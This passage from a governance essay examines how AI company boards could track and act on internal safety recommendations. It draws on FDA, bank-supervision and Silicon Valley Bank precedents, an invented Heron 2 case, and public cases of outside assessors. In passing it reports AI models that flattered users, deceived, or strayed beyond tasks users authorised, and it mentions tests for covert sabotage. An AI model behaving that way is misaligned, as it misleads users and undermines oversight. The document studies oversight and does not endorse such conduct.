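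The FDA also controls when it hears advice. Its leaders generally decide whether to convene a committee, what to ask it and what to do with the answer, and they do not routinely explain these choices (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*). The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while the FDA's rate of agreement with the committees stayed fairly steady. Across all its committees, the FDA held 38 meetings in 2024 but only 11 between January and early November 2025, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. An agency or company can therefore keep a high agreement rate while asking for less advice, so an AI company should also count the launches on which nobody consulted the safety staff.

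Disagreements among the FDA's own employees are a closer parallel to advice inside a company. When the FDA approves a new drug, it must publish the reviews by its scientists and managers. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines the files on 174 drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. The files recorded at least one disagreement for 42 of the drugs (24%), including 12 where staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all.

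The study covered only approved drugs, so it left out any drug that the FDA rejected because a reviewer objected. The FDA attached further requirements to 11 of the 12 drugs, such as studies after approval or a plan to manage the drug's risks. These may have been a compromise with the objectors, but MacGregor and colleagues did not compare them with the requirements on drugs that nobody opposed. An AI company that studied only the models it released would likewise miss any launch that its safety staff had prevented.

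### Advice that decides, informs or justifies

A recommendation can be useful to a company without changing the decision it was written for. Researchers who study how governments use evidence have worked on this problem since the 1970s. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) cites a widely used classification by the sociologist Carol Weiss. Instrumental use means applying research directly to a decision. Conceptual use means research changes how people think about a problem. Tactical use, which other researchers call symbolic, includes citing research to support a position someone already holds.

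A sign of instrumental use at an AI company would be a launch plan that changed soon after a recommendation, with a log entry that gives the recommendation as the reason. The delay in giving developers access to Heron 2 would be an example. Examining contested recommendations detects instrumental use better than it detects other kinds of use.

Conceptual use may be more common. Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research more to understand problems than to find solutions, in an article that *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* calls a classic. At an AI company, conceptual use would show up as changes in the first drafts of later launch plans. If the plan for Heron 3 included a test with whole conversations before any safety adviser asked for it, the product team had probably learned something from Marsh. It might also have learned from a competitor's accident, so an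 auditor should ask the team where the idea came from.

This kind of learning can make the figures for contested advice look worse. Suppose that over the next two years the product teams add the three measures they had previously accepted to their own plans, but still refuse the other seven. The safety staff no longer need to argue for the three, so only the seven refused measures are still contested. The share of contested advice that the company follows falls from 30% to zero, even though the advice has had a lasting effect. A company should therefore track how its first drafts change over time as well as this rate.

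Alkin and King's *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* describes a later addition called process use, in which people benefit from taking part in an evaluation, whatever it finds. For example, an engineer who helps with a safety test might start running similar tests on other products. This effect would appear in the engineer's test records, not in the company's response to any recommendation.

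Advice used to justify a decision is the easiest kind to mistake for advice that influenced it. The FDA openly values its advisory committees partly because they give its decisions credibility. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, suggests that the agency also avoids reconvening committees before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. That is an inference about motives, and the agency may also avoid a second meeting because it takes time and money. But the FDA has good reason to worry about public disagreement. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although no committee member had voted in favour, and Daval and Kesselheim describe the outcry among experts as unprecedented in the agency's history.

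The clearest sign that a company sought advice to justify a decision it had already made would be a commitment that came before the request. If the company promised customers a launch date on 1 March, then asked its safety staff on 4 March whether the launch was acceptable, the decision probably did not depend on their approval. Another sign would be an announcement that quoted the staff's approval but left out their conditions. Asking for a second opinion on a settled plan is not necessarily dishonest, and it may catch a serious mistake. To find out whether the request was genuine, an auditor could ask the executive what answer would have stopped the launch, and check whether anyone had prepared for that answer, for example by drafting a notice of delay.

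## What a board should receive and do

A register and an uptake rate are of little use unless someone who can overrule the executives reads them and acts on them. In most companies, that is the board of directors or a committee of directors responsible for safety. US bank regulators have sent boards written lists of problems for years, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows how this practice can go wrong.

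### Findings addressed to directors

Bank examiners call an important problem a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. Under the Federal Reserve's 2013 *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, examiners generally address both kinds of finding to the board and set a deadline. The board must reply in writing. A finding stays open until examiners confirm that the bank has corrected the problem. If the bank is too slow, examiners can upgrade an ordinary finding to an immediate one or consider enforcement action.

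The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, limits each finding to one concern. Its *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) also requires examiners to give the cause, the possible consequences, the correction they expect, and the person responsible for it. Examiners label each finding as new, repeat, self-identified or past due. An AI company could use the same labels, especially "repeat", which the OCC applies to a problem that returns within three years of being closed.

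These findings have more force than safety advice inside an AI company because a bank has to correct the problems they identify. Directors can still neglect the findings.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve counted 31 open findings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, in the *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review.

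The Federal Reserve also published the full list, which can be sorted by urgency and age.

| Subject | Open findings | Immediate | More than a year old |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital planning | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Liquidity (having enough cash to pay depositors) | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Governance and controls | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 12 | 15 |

Five of the 12 immediate findings were more than a year old, and one dated from June 2020. The Federal Reserve gives a total of 31 findings for both the end of 2022 and the day the bank failed, although one finding on the list dates from 31 January 2023. Both totals can be right if examiners closed another finding early that year. The total of 31 leaves out four findings on consumer protection.

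Directors could learn little from the length of the list about what would destroy the bank. About 13 of the findings concerned technology and data, and only one, from November 2022, concerned interest rate risk modelling. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in that area in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but mentioned them only in advisory comments. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners needed to direct their attention to such core financial risks. The six liquidity findings were closer to the cause of the failure, and all had been open for 16 months.

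The directors also knew about weaknesses in their own work. In a letter to them dated 31 May 2022 and made public the following year, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator issued immediate findings on the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit. The bank had until 31 August to assess the gaps and produce plans. All three findings were still open when it failed more than nine months after the letter, and examiners had not confirmed that it had fixed the problems. The bank may still have met the deadline for the plans.

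According to the Federal Reserve, the bank's board put short-term profits ahead of risk management and often treated findings as a compliance exercise. Senior managers' pay depended on earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. When the bank exceeded its own limit for interest rate risk, managers changed the assumptions in their model in April 2022 instead of reducing the risk.

The regulators were slow too. In August 2022 they rated the bank's governance "deficient", which created a presumption that they would take informal enforcement action. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement for the bank to sign, partly because they were considering whether upcoming examinations would add anything, and the bank failed before they delivered the agreement. The bank had lacked a chief risk officer since April 2022, but supervisors decided not to cite it for a violation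 because it was looking for someone to fill the job (Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*). The Federal Reserve acknowledges that its inspector general had found the same pattern in earlier bank failures, where examiners identified serious risks but acted too late.

The bank's directors had a written list of serious problems, with deadlines, and did not get them fixed in time. A more active board might not have saved the bank, and the causes of a single failure are hard to separate. But an AI company's board could make the same mistake with a list of safety recommendations, so the report it receives should put the most dangerous items first and specify the decisions directors need to make.

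### The quarterly report

Each quarter, the safety committee should receive a page showing which recommendations are new, overdue or rejected, who overrode any of them and why, and whether completed work passed an independent check. The page should list severe recommendations, meaning those in the top two of the company's four severity levels, individually.

The specimen below uses the invented company that released Heron 2 in its chat app with a faulty safety filter.

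| Item | 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prepared by | Ruth Adeyemi, head of internal audit, who sent it to directors and executives at the same time on 7 April |
| Open recommendations | 14 at the start, plus 11 new and 1 reopened, minus 7 implemented and 2 closed as not implemented, leaving 17 |
| Answers to the 11 new ones | 7 accepted, 1 accepted in part, 2 rejected, 1 not yet due |
| Overdue | 4 of the 17, including 2 severe ones |
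| Severity ratings changed | None |
| Override, no. 38 | Tomas Berg, chief product officer, launched a Portuguese version without a second round of tests. His reason: the first round found only minor faults |
| Override, no. 41 (severe) | Joan Pryor, chief executive, launched Heron 2 in the chat app with the old filter. Her reasons: the daily message limit and a promise to customers |
| Severe, no. 19 | Reopened and overdue. Contractors can again copy model files to their own laptops. Owner: Priya Nair, head of security |
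| Severe, no. 27 | 62 days overdue. Two people should have to approve any change to the safety filter. Owner: Berg, who says he is short of engineers |
| Severe, no. 43 | Rejected by Pryor. Helen Marsh, of the biological risk testing team, asked the company not to promise launch dates before safety tests finish. Pryor says customers need notice |
| Independent re-checks | 6 completed recommendations tested; 5 passed and 1 failed (no. 19) |
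| Next launch | Heron 2 for outside developers, in mid-April if the new filter passes its test |
| Committee's earlier decisions | On 6 March, directors allowed the chat app launch but asked Berg for weekly figures on suspicious conversations. He has sent none |
| Decisions needed | Uphold or reverse the rejection of no. 43; set a final date for no. 27; get the missing figures from Berg |

The row on earlier decisions records what the directors themselves did. If they ask Berg for figures and then forget about them, they will see the request again in the next report. The final row makes it harder for them to "note" the report and move on to the next agenda item.

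Directors also need to know when a list has become shorter because someone changed the rules. US bank regulators, for example, have recently narrowed what counts as a formal finding. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) describes a joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that limits findings to violations of banking law and imprudent practices that have caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. Examiners can raise lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which nobody has to show the board. The rule's effective date is 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable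 standards through guidance.

Regulators have also applied the narrower approach to old findings. The Federal Reserve closed or downgraded "a number of" them to match its new principles, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. The OCC began a similar review in February (Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026)). A shorter list might have helped Silicon Valley Bank's directors concentrate on the financial dangers. But a bank's total can now fall without the bank fixing anything, and examiners had first raised Silicon Valley Bank's interest rate problem in advisory comments. An AI company can leave minor items out of its report to the board, but it should include how many recommendations it has downgraded.

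*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) also changed how Federal Reserve examiners re-check corrections. Examiners should rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm a correction, unless the auditors are ineffective or haven't checked it. Examiners should not test whether the correction lasts, but should issue a new finding if it doesn't. This avoids duplicate work and lets banks close findings sooner. It would suit AI companies less well, because they change their products so often. In the specimen, the auditors discovered the contractors' copying only because they tested the safeguard again three months after closing the recommendation.

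### Who writes the report, and who employs them

The head of internal audit should prepare the report from the register. The chief executive and other executives whose decisions appear in it can correct factual errors and attach a reply, but should not otherwise edit the text or decide when directors receive it. Pryor, for example, would have a reason to describe her override as "a phased launch with additional safeguards". Management at Silicon Valley Bank did not properly highlight the liquidity problems to the board until November 2022, although the bank had been failing its own stress tests since July.

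A report can be independent of management and still not be useful. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that the bank's internal auditors did not give directors an adequate analysis of outstanding problems or plans for dealing with overdue ones. The audit committee had not made clear what it needed. An AI company's directors should therefore specify the report's contents themselves and change them only by a recorded vote.

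Directors also need to hear from safety staff without executives in the room. The bank's risk committee had never held a private session with the chief risk officer, and regulators told the board to arrange such sessions with the heads of risk and audit. At an AI company, the committee should meet the heads of safety and internal audit privately every quarter. If the sessions are routine, asking for one does not look like an accusation. Directors should also speak to at least one person who wrote a rejected recommendation, since the head of safety may have softened that person's concerns. They could ask staff what they wanted to recommend but didn't, and which launch worries them most.

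Private meetings offer little protection if the chief executive can dismiss whoever speaks frankly. Silicon Valley Bank's directors relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor. An AI company's committee should itself assess the heads of safety and internal audit, approve their appointment, pay and dismissal, and interview them if they resign. Their bonuses should not depend on launch dates.

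The head of safety would still work with the chief executive every day, which is necessary for giving early advice. Board approval could make it slower to remove a head of safety who is bad at the job, but the committee can approve a justified dismissal within days. A chief executive who has to explain the reasons is also less likely to dismiss someone for an inconvenient warning. Chief executives can also weaken a team by cutting its staff or computing budget, so large cuts to either should require the committee's approval.

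### What the committee does, and when

The committee should agree on its responses before it faces a particular case. Otherwise an executive can always argue that the delay in question is exceptional. The time limits below are suggestions, and a company could reasonably choose others.

| Situation | Committee's response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An executive rejects a recommendation without reasons, or a standing recommendation is 30 days overdue | Ask the executive for written reasons | 7 days |
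| A severe standing recommendation is overdue, or any other is 90 days overdue | Question the executive in person and set a final date | Next quarterly meeting |
| A re-check fails, or the adviser and the executive disagree about the facts | Commission a check by someone who works for neither of them | 30 days, or before the launch if sooner |
| An executive rejects, only partly accepts or does not answer a severe release recommendation | Decide whether to stop the release | 24 hours, during which the company cannot launch |
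| An executive misses the committee's final date | Ask the full board to cut the executive's bonus or suspend the product | 14 days |

Silicon Valley Bank's regulators had a threshold for enforcement, but nothing happened automatically while they prepared their response. When a release recommendation is severe, the launch should therefore stay on hold until the committee decides. Slow directors could then delay a harmless product, so the rule should cover only the top two severity levels. It should also exempt urgent repairs to a product already in use, where waiting could be more dangerous than acting.

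### Reaching directors before the launch

A quarterly report reaches directors too late for them to act on most release recommendations. If an executive overrides one the day after a board meeting, directors may not hear about it for three months. OpenAI's safety committee and board, for example, could lose the chance to use their power to delay a release.

The register should send an alert as soon as an executive refuses a severe release recommendation, accepts only part of it, or misses the deadline to answer. The alert should go to the committee's chair and two other directors on call that week. They need the original recommendation, the test results, the executive's reasons, the adviser's reply and the planned launch time. Neither the executive nor the head of safety should be able to hold the alert back.

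In the Heron 2 case, the directors would get the alert on the afternoon of Thursday 5 March and speak to Marsh and Pryor separately on Friday. If Pryor's answers didn't satisfy them, they could stop the chat app launch with the weekend and Monday still left before it. In the specimen they allowed the launch, and the record would include their names and reasons alongside Pryor's.

If a recommendation arrives on the morning of a launch, perhaps because a test has just finished, the same 24-hour hold would apply. Product teams would dislike this, but they could reduce the risk of a delay by finishing tests earlier. If the safety team issues ten severe recommendations a year, as in the earlier invented example, directors should expect a handful of urgent calls at most. If they get many more, either the safety team is probably rating too many problems as severe or executives are refusing too many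 recommendations, and directors should find out which.

### The legal duty to monitor

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large US companies are, also have a legal reason to want this information. Under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for making no good-faith effort to monitor its central risks, or for consciously ignoring warning signs. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak at an ice cream maker, applied the doctrine to product safety. Shareholders seldom win, and Mondaq (2021) quotes a judge who called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law".

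Boeing's shareholders got further in court than most. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, they alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two (The D&O Diary (2021)). The Delaware Court of Chancery let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the company's officers in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

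The ruling still matters for what boards write down. The law firm Weil (2021) notes that the judge examined what board documents showed directors doing about safety. If the documents contained nothing in the directors' favour, she was willing to infer that no such evidence existed. According to *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), this was one of several recent cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product safety disaster. A quarterly report would help directors prove that they had a monitoring system, but it would also prove that they had seen the warnings, which would count against them if they did nothing.

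Directors can meet this duty without agreeing with the safety staff. If they read Marsh's objection, questioned Pryor and allowed the launch in good faith, they would probably have met it, even if someone later misused the model. The doctrine therefore supports having a reporting system and paying attention to it, but does little to make directors choose caution.

The doctrine is largely untested for AI companies. The operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors more freedom to delay a profitable launch, but it does not let members of the public sue them for failing to delay one. Damages in an oversight case normally go to the company, not to people its products have harmed.

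Who would enforce the duty also depends on who controls each company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's operating company. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the state attorney general would be the main person who could challenge its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors who care about safety, but that is different from checking whether they read their reports. At Google DeepMind, the duty would fall mainly on the directors of its parent company, Alphabet. They oversee many other businesses and could argue that one model's safety is less central to Alphabet than aircraft safety is to Boeing.

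### Can directors judge an override?

One objection to giving directors this role is that they may know too little about AI to second-guess a chief executive. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, gives this some support. It found that the bank's board lacked large-bank experience and did not fully understand how the bank's risks had accumulated. AI is at least as hard to understand as banking, and directors with 24 hours to decide might side with whoever sounds more confident.

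However, many of the questions do not require technical knowledge. A director can see that Berg has sent no figures, that a recommendation is 62 days overdue, or that Pryor's reason does not address the attack the testers described. For harder questions, Gomez and colleagues discuss a team in which a permanent head of internal audit brings in outside specialists. The committee could keep two or three such specialists on call, with security clearance arranged in advance. At least one director should also have worked on AI safety or security, so that the committee knows when it needs help.

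Directors' lack of independence is harder to solve. They may own shares that rise after a successful launch, owe their seats to the chief executive, or have approved the strategy that made the launch urgent. Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal auditors, and the same could happen to directors. Directors with a large financial interest in a launch should not vote on whether to stop it, and the chief executive should not choose the committee's members. Even these rules would achieve little if the chief executive or a few founders could replace the whole board.

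Directors may also interfere too much. They are supposed to oversee managers, not run the company, and a committee that reopened every disagreement would slow the work and might make worse decisions than the executives. The thresholds limit this by leaving ordinary rejections to executives as long as they give reasons. Directors can reasonably intervene on a severe risk even though they know less than the chief executive, because they can get technical advice and have less to lose personally from a late launch.

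## What outsiders can find out, and what the public cases show

Directors can ask to see a company's register of safety advice, but journalists, researchers and most regulators have to rely on what becomes public. The best evidence would come from outside assessors who work inside the company and can publish what they find. Recommendations that an outside body publishes along with the company's answers are the next best, followed by reports required by law, court documents, and accounts by current or former staff.

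This order reflects how much of a company's conduct each source covers and how easily others can check it. A court document can reveal far more about a single decision than any of the company's regulatory filings.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both made arrangements in the autumn of 2026 for outside assessors to work on their premises. Anthropic's arrangement goes further. On 15 October, it announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had "employee-like access" to the company (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set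 in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

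In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. These are strong objections when the question is how dangerous a model is, because the science is young, but they matter less when the question is whether companies follow recommendations. An assessor can report that staff made 12 recommendations and executives followed five without revealing how the company trains its models, and a second assessor with the same access could repeat the count.

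Anthropic's assessors appear to be able to see internal advice. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees, and verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. METR has also seen some internal criticism. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But assessors who can read the advice don't have to count it, and METR's published work on Anthropic has mainly concerned the risks of the models.

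OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their assignments, using the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and in two of the assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI | Notable limit |
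|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | Analysing what happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
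| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

None of these assignments covers whether executives follow their safety staff's advice. The assessors may still see some of that advice, for example in the safety case documents that Transluce can read, but they would have trouble publishing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Staff often give advice in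 chat messages, so without Slack access an assessor would miss much of the evidence needed to check a register.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish would also hide one of the most useful kinds of case, in which OpenAI shelves a model because its safety staff object. The model stays internal, so Transluce cannot publish results about it. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

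These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the text before METR could publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI now wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, and it could help to measure uptake if assessors published the date of each finding beside the date of the fix.

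Money may affect the assessors' independence. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but a joint project of this size gives it a reason to avoid a public quarrel.

### Advice published with the company's answer

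Outside reviewers have published advice to AI companies in enough detail to compare it with what the companies did. Such advice is only a proxy for internal advice, because the company decides when to ask for a review and what it covers, the reviewers don't work for the executives they advise, and both sides know that the exchange may become public.

The best example is gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards to such models or revoke access after release, so advice has to come before then to be useful. To find out what a malicious user could achieve, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it more dangerous, then asked outside experts to criticise their method.

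OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group received 17 recommendations from METR (2025). In its model card, OpenAI reported acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations it counted from all its outside reviewers (50%). The 11 included 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent (75%) and 2 of the other 10. An appendix separates the recommendations it implemented from those it did not adopt.

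If all 17 of METR's recommendations are among the 22, the other reviewers made the remaining five. OpenAI must then have adopted between 6 and 11 of METR's, or 35% to 65%.

OpenAI had already excluded the most demanding kinds of advice. A recommendation was in scope only if it concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out the models' dangerous abilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR could not use this review to propose a three-month delay or to argue against releasing the models. The 50% figure therefore reflects how OpenAI responded to small technical requests, and OpenAI might have been much less likely to follow advice to stop a launch.

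METR reviews a risk report from Anthropic, Anthropic revises the text, and METR may then review the new version. The first such review (METR, 2025) covered a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and listed the kinds of evidence Anthropic had shared. Alongside it, Anthropic published a review by its own alignment stress-testing team, a rare public example of criticism from inside an AI company.

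In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differ. METR also read the unredacted report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This lets outsiders judge some of the company's reasons for withholding evidence without seeing the evidence.

The review that followed in May gave more specific advice. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one in its summary. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and asked for other evidence that could give earlier warning of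 progress. It published its original review with an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Publishing both reviews is good practice because it lets outsiders see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. But a revised report doesn't prove that the next survey had a larger sample. Under the accident investigators' system, the advice about the survey would remain "Open – Acceptable Response" until Anthropic had run a better survey.

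METR and Anthropic have also disagreed openly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a finding rather than a recommendation, so it doesn't belong in an uptake rate.

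### What the law makes companies report

Three sets of rules cover safety reporting by large AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025.

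| Rules | What the developer must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
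| RAISE Act | A framework and model reports similar to California's | The public |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code | A framework, and a report on each model that justifies accepting its risks | The EU's AI Office; the public receives summaries only where they are needed to reduce risk |
| EU code | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

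None of these reports has to include what the company's safety staff recommended or what the executives did about it. The EU code comes closest, because it requires a model report to describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether people outside the company influenced the decision. A company could fully meet this requirement without mentioning that its own biological risk team had objected. The AI Office can ask for further documents, but the public would not normally see them.

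A separate provision of SB 53 looks more like following up on recommendations. A large developer must give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the actions the company has taken in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, although it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

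If an executive rejected a safety employee's recommendation, the employee could use this channel, but only for extreme risks. The employee would then receive regular answers, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't guarantee. The directors would also hear about the disagreement, though a quarterly report could reach them after the launch. The answers stay inside the company. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of the reports employees make to the state, but those totals won't show how often companies act on safety advice.

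### Internal advice that became public

Outsiders know of few cases in which an AI company's staff gave advice and the company's response became public. Each case below lacks some information that a register would contain.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a company holding back a model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped plans to release it in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

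This is good evidence that a safety concern stopped a launch, but weaker evidence that executives followed a recommendation, because nobody has published one. Jain's staff may have asked for the delay and persuaded the chief executive, or the model may have failed a test that everyone had already agreed would block its release. Staff may also have asked for something stricter than a delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted the advice in full without seeing the original request.

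On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

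The testers' doubts were correct, but OpenAI's published account reports only a concern, not a recommendation such as "delay the update until we have tested it for flattery". The company had no specific test for flattery before the launch, so a tester would have had little evidence to support such a request. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the main measurements looked good. The testers seem to have influenced the company's later rules more than the decision they were asked about, although the public embarrassment probably mattered too.

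The evidence about Meta comes from a lawsuit. In January 2026 a New Mexico court made public a filing by the state's attorney general that quoted internal messages about Meta's companion chatbots. According to Reuters, safety staff had objected in early 2024 to chatbots that could have romantic or sexual conversations with minors. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg rejected his staff's recommendations. One employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had resisted, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision.

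Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked documents to give an inaccurate picture. Its spokesman said the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters who were under 18. If so, the company accepted part of what its staff wanted. None of the messages in the filing came from Zuckerberg, so the public evidence for his decision is second-hand. Shortly before the filing became public, Meta announced that it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until it built a new version with parental controls. Public pressure and the approaching trial may have influenced this decision more than the advice from two years earlier.

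In an older case, an employee and a company gave incompatible accounts of the same recommendation. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020. The team had earlier written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its researchers had found that the tool could produce images that were hard to tell apart from real artists' work. They suggested stopping users from entering the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for those artists' work.

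Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several test countries anyway. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that it still had other staff working on responsible AI. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft chose a different remedy. A register with a field for closing evidence would have shown whether the modification worked. Three years later, outsiders still cannot verify either account.

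The table summarizes the cases. The confidence ratings show how well the public evidence establishes what was advised and how the company responded, not whether the company made a good decision.

| Advice | Date | Response | Outcome | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **External:** 22 changes to OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, from METR and other reviewers | Before August 2025 | Acted on 11, did not adopt 11 | OpenAI released the models | OpenAI and METR | High for the total, lower for METR's share |
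| **External:** METR's criticism of Anthropic's sabotage report | February–March 2026 | Anthropic revised the report | METR reviewed both versions | METR | High that the text changed, moderate that METR caused it |
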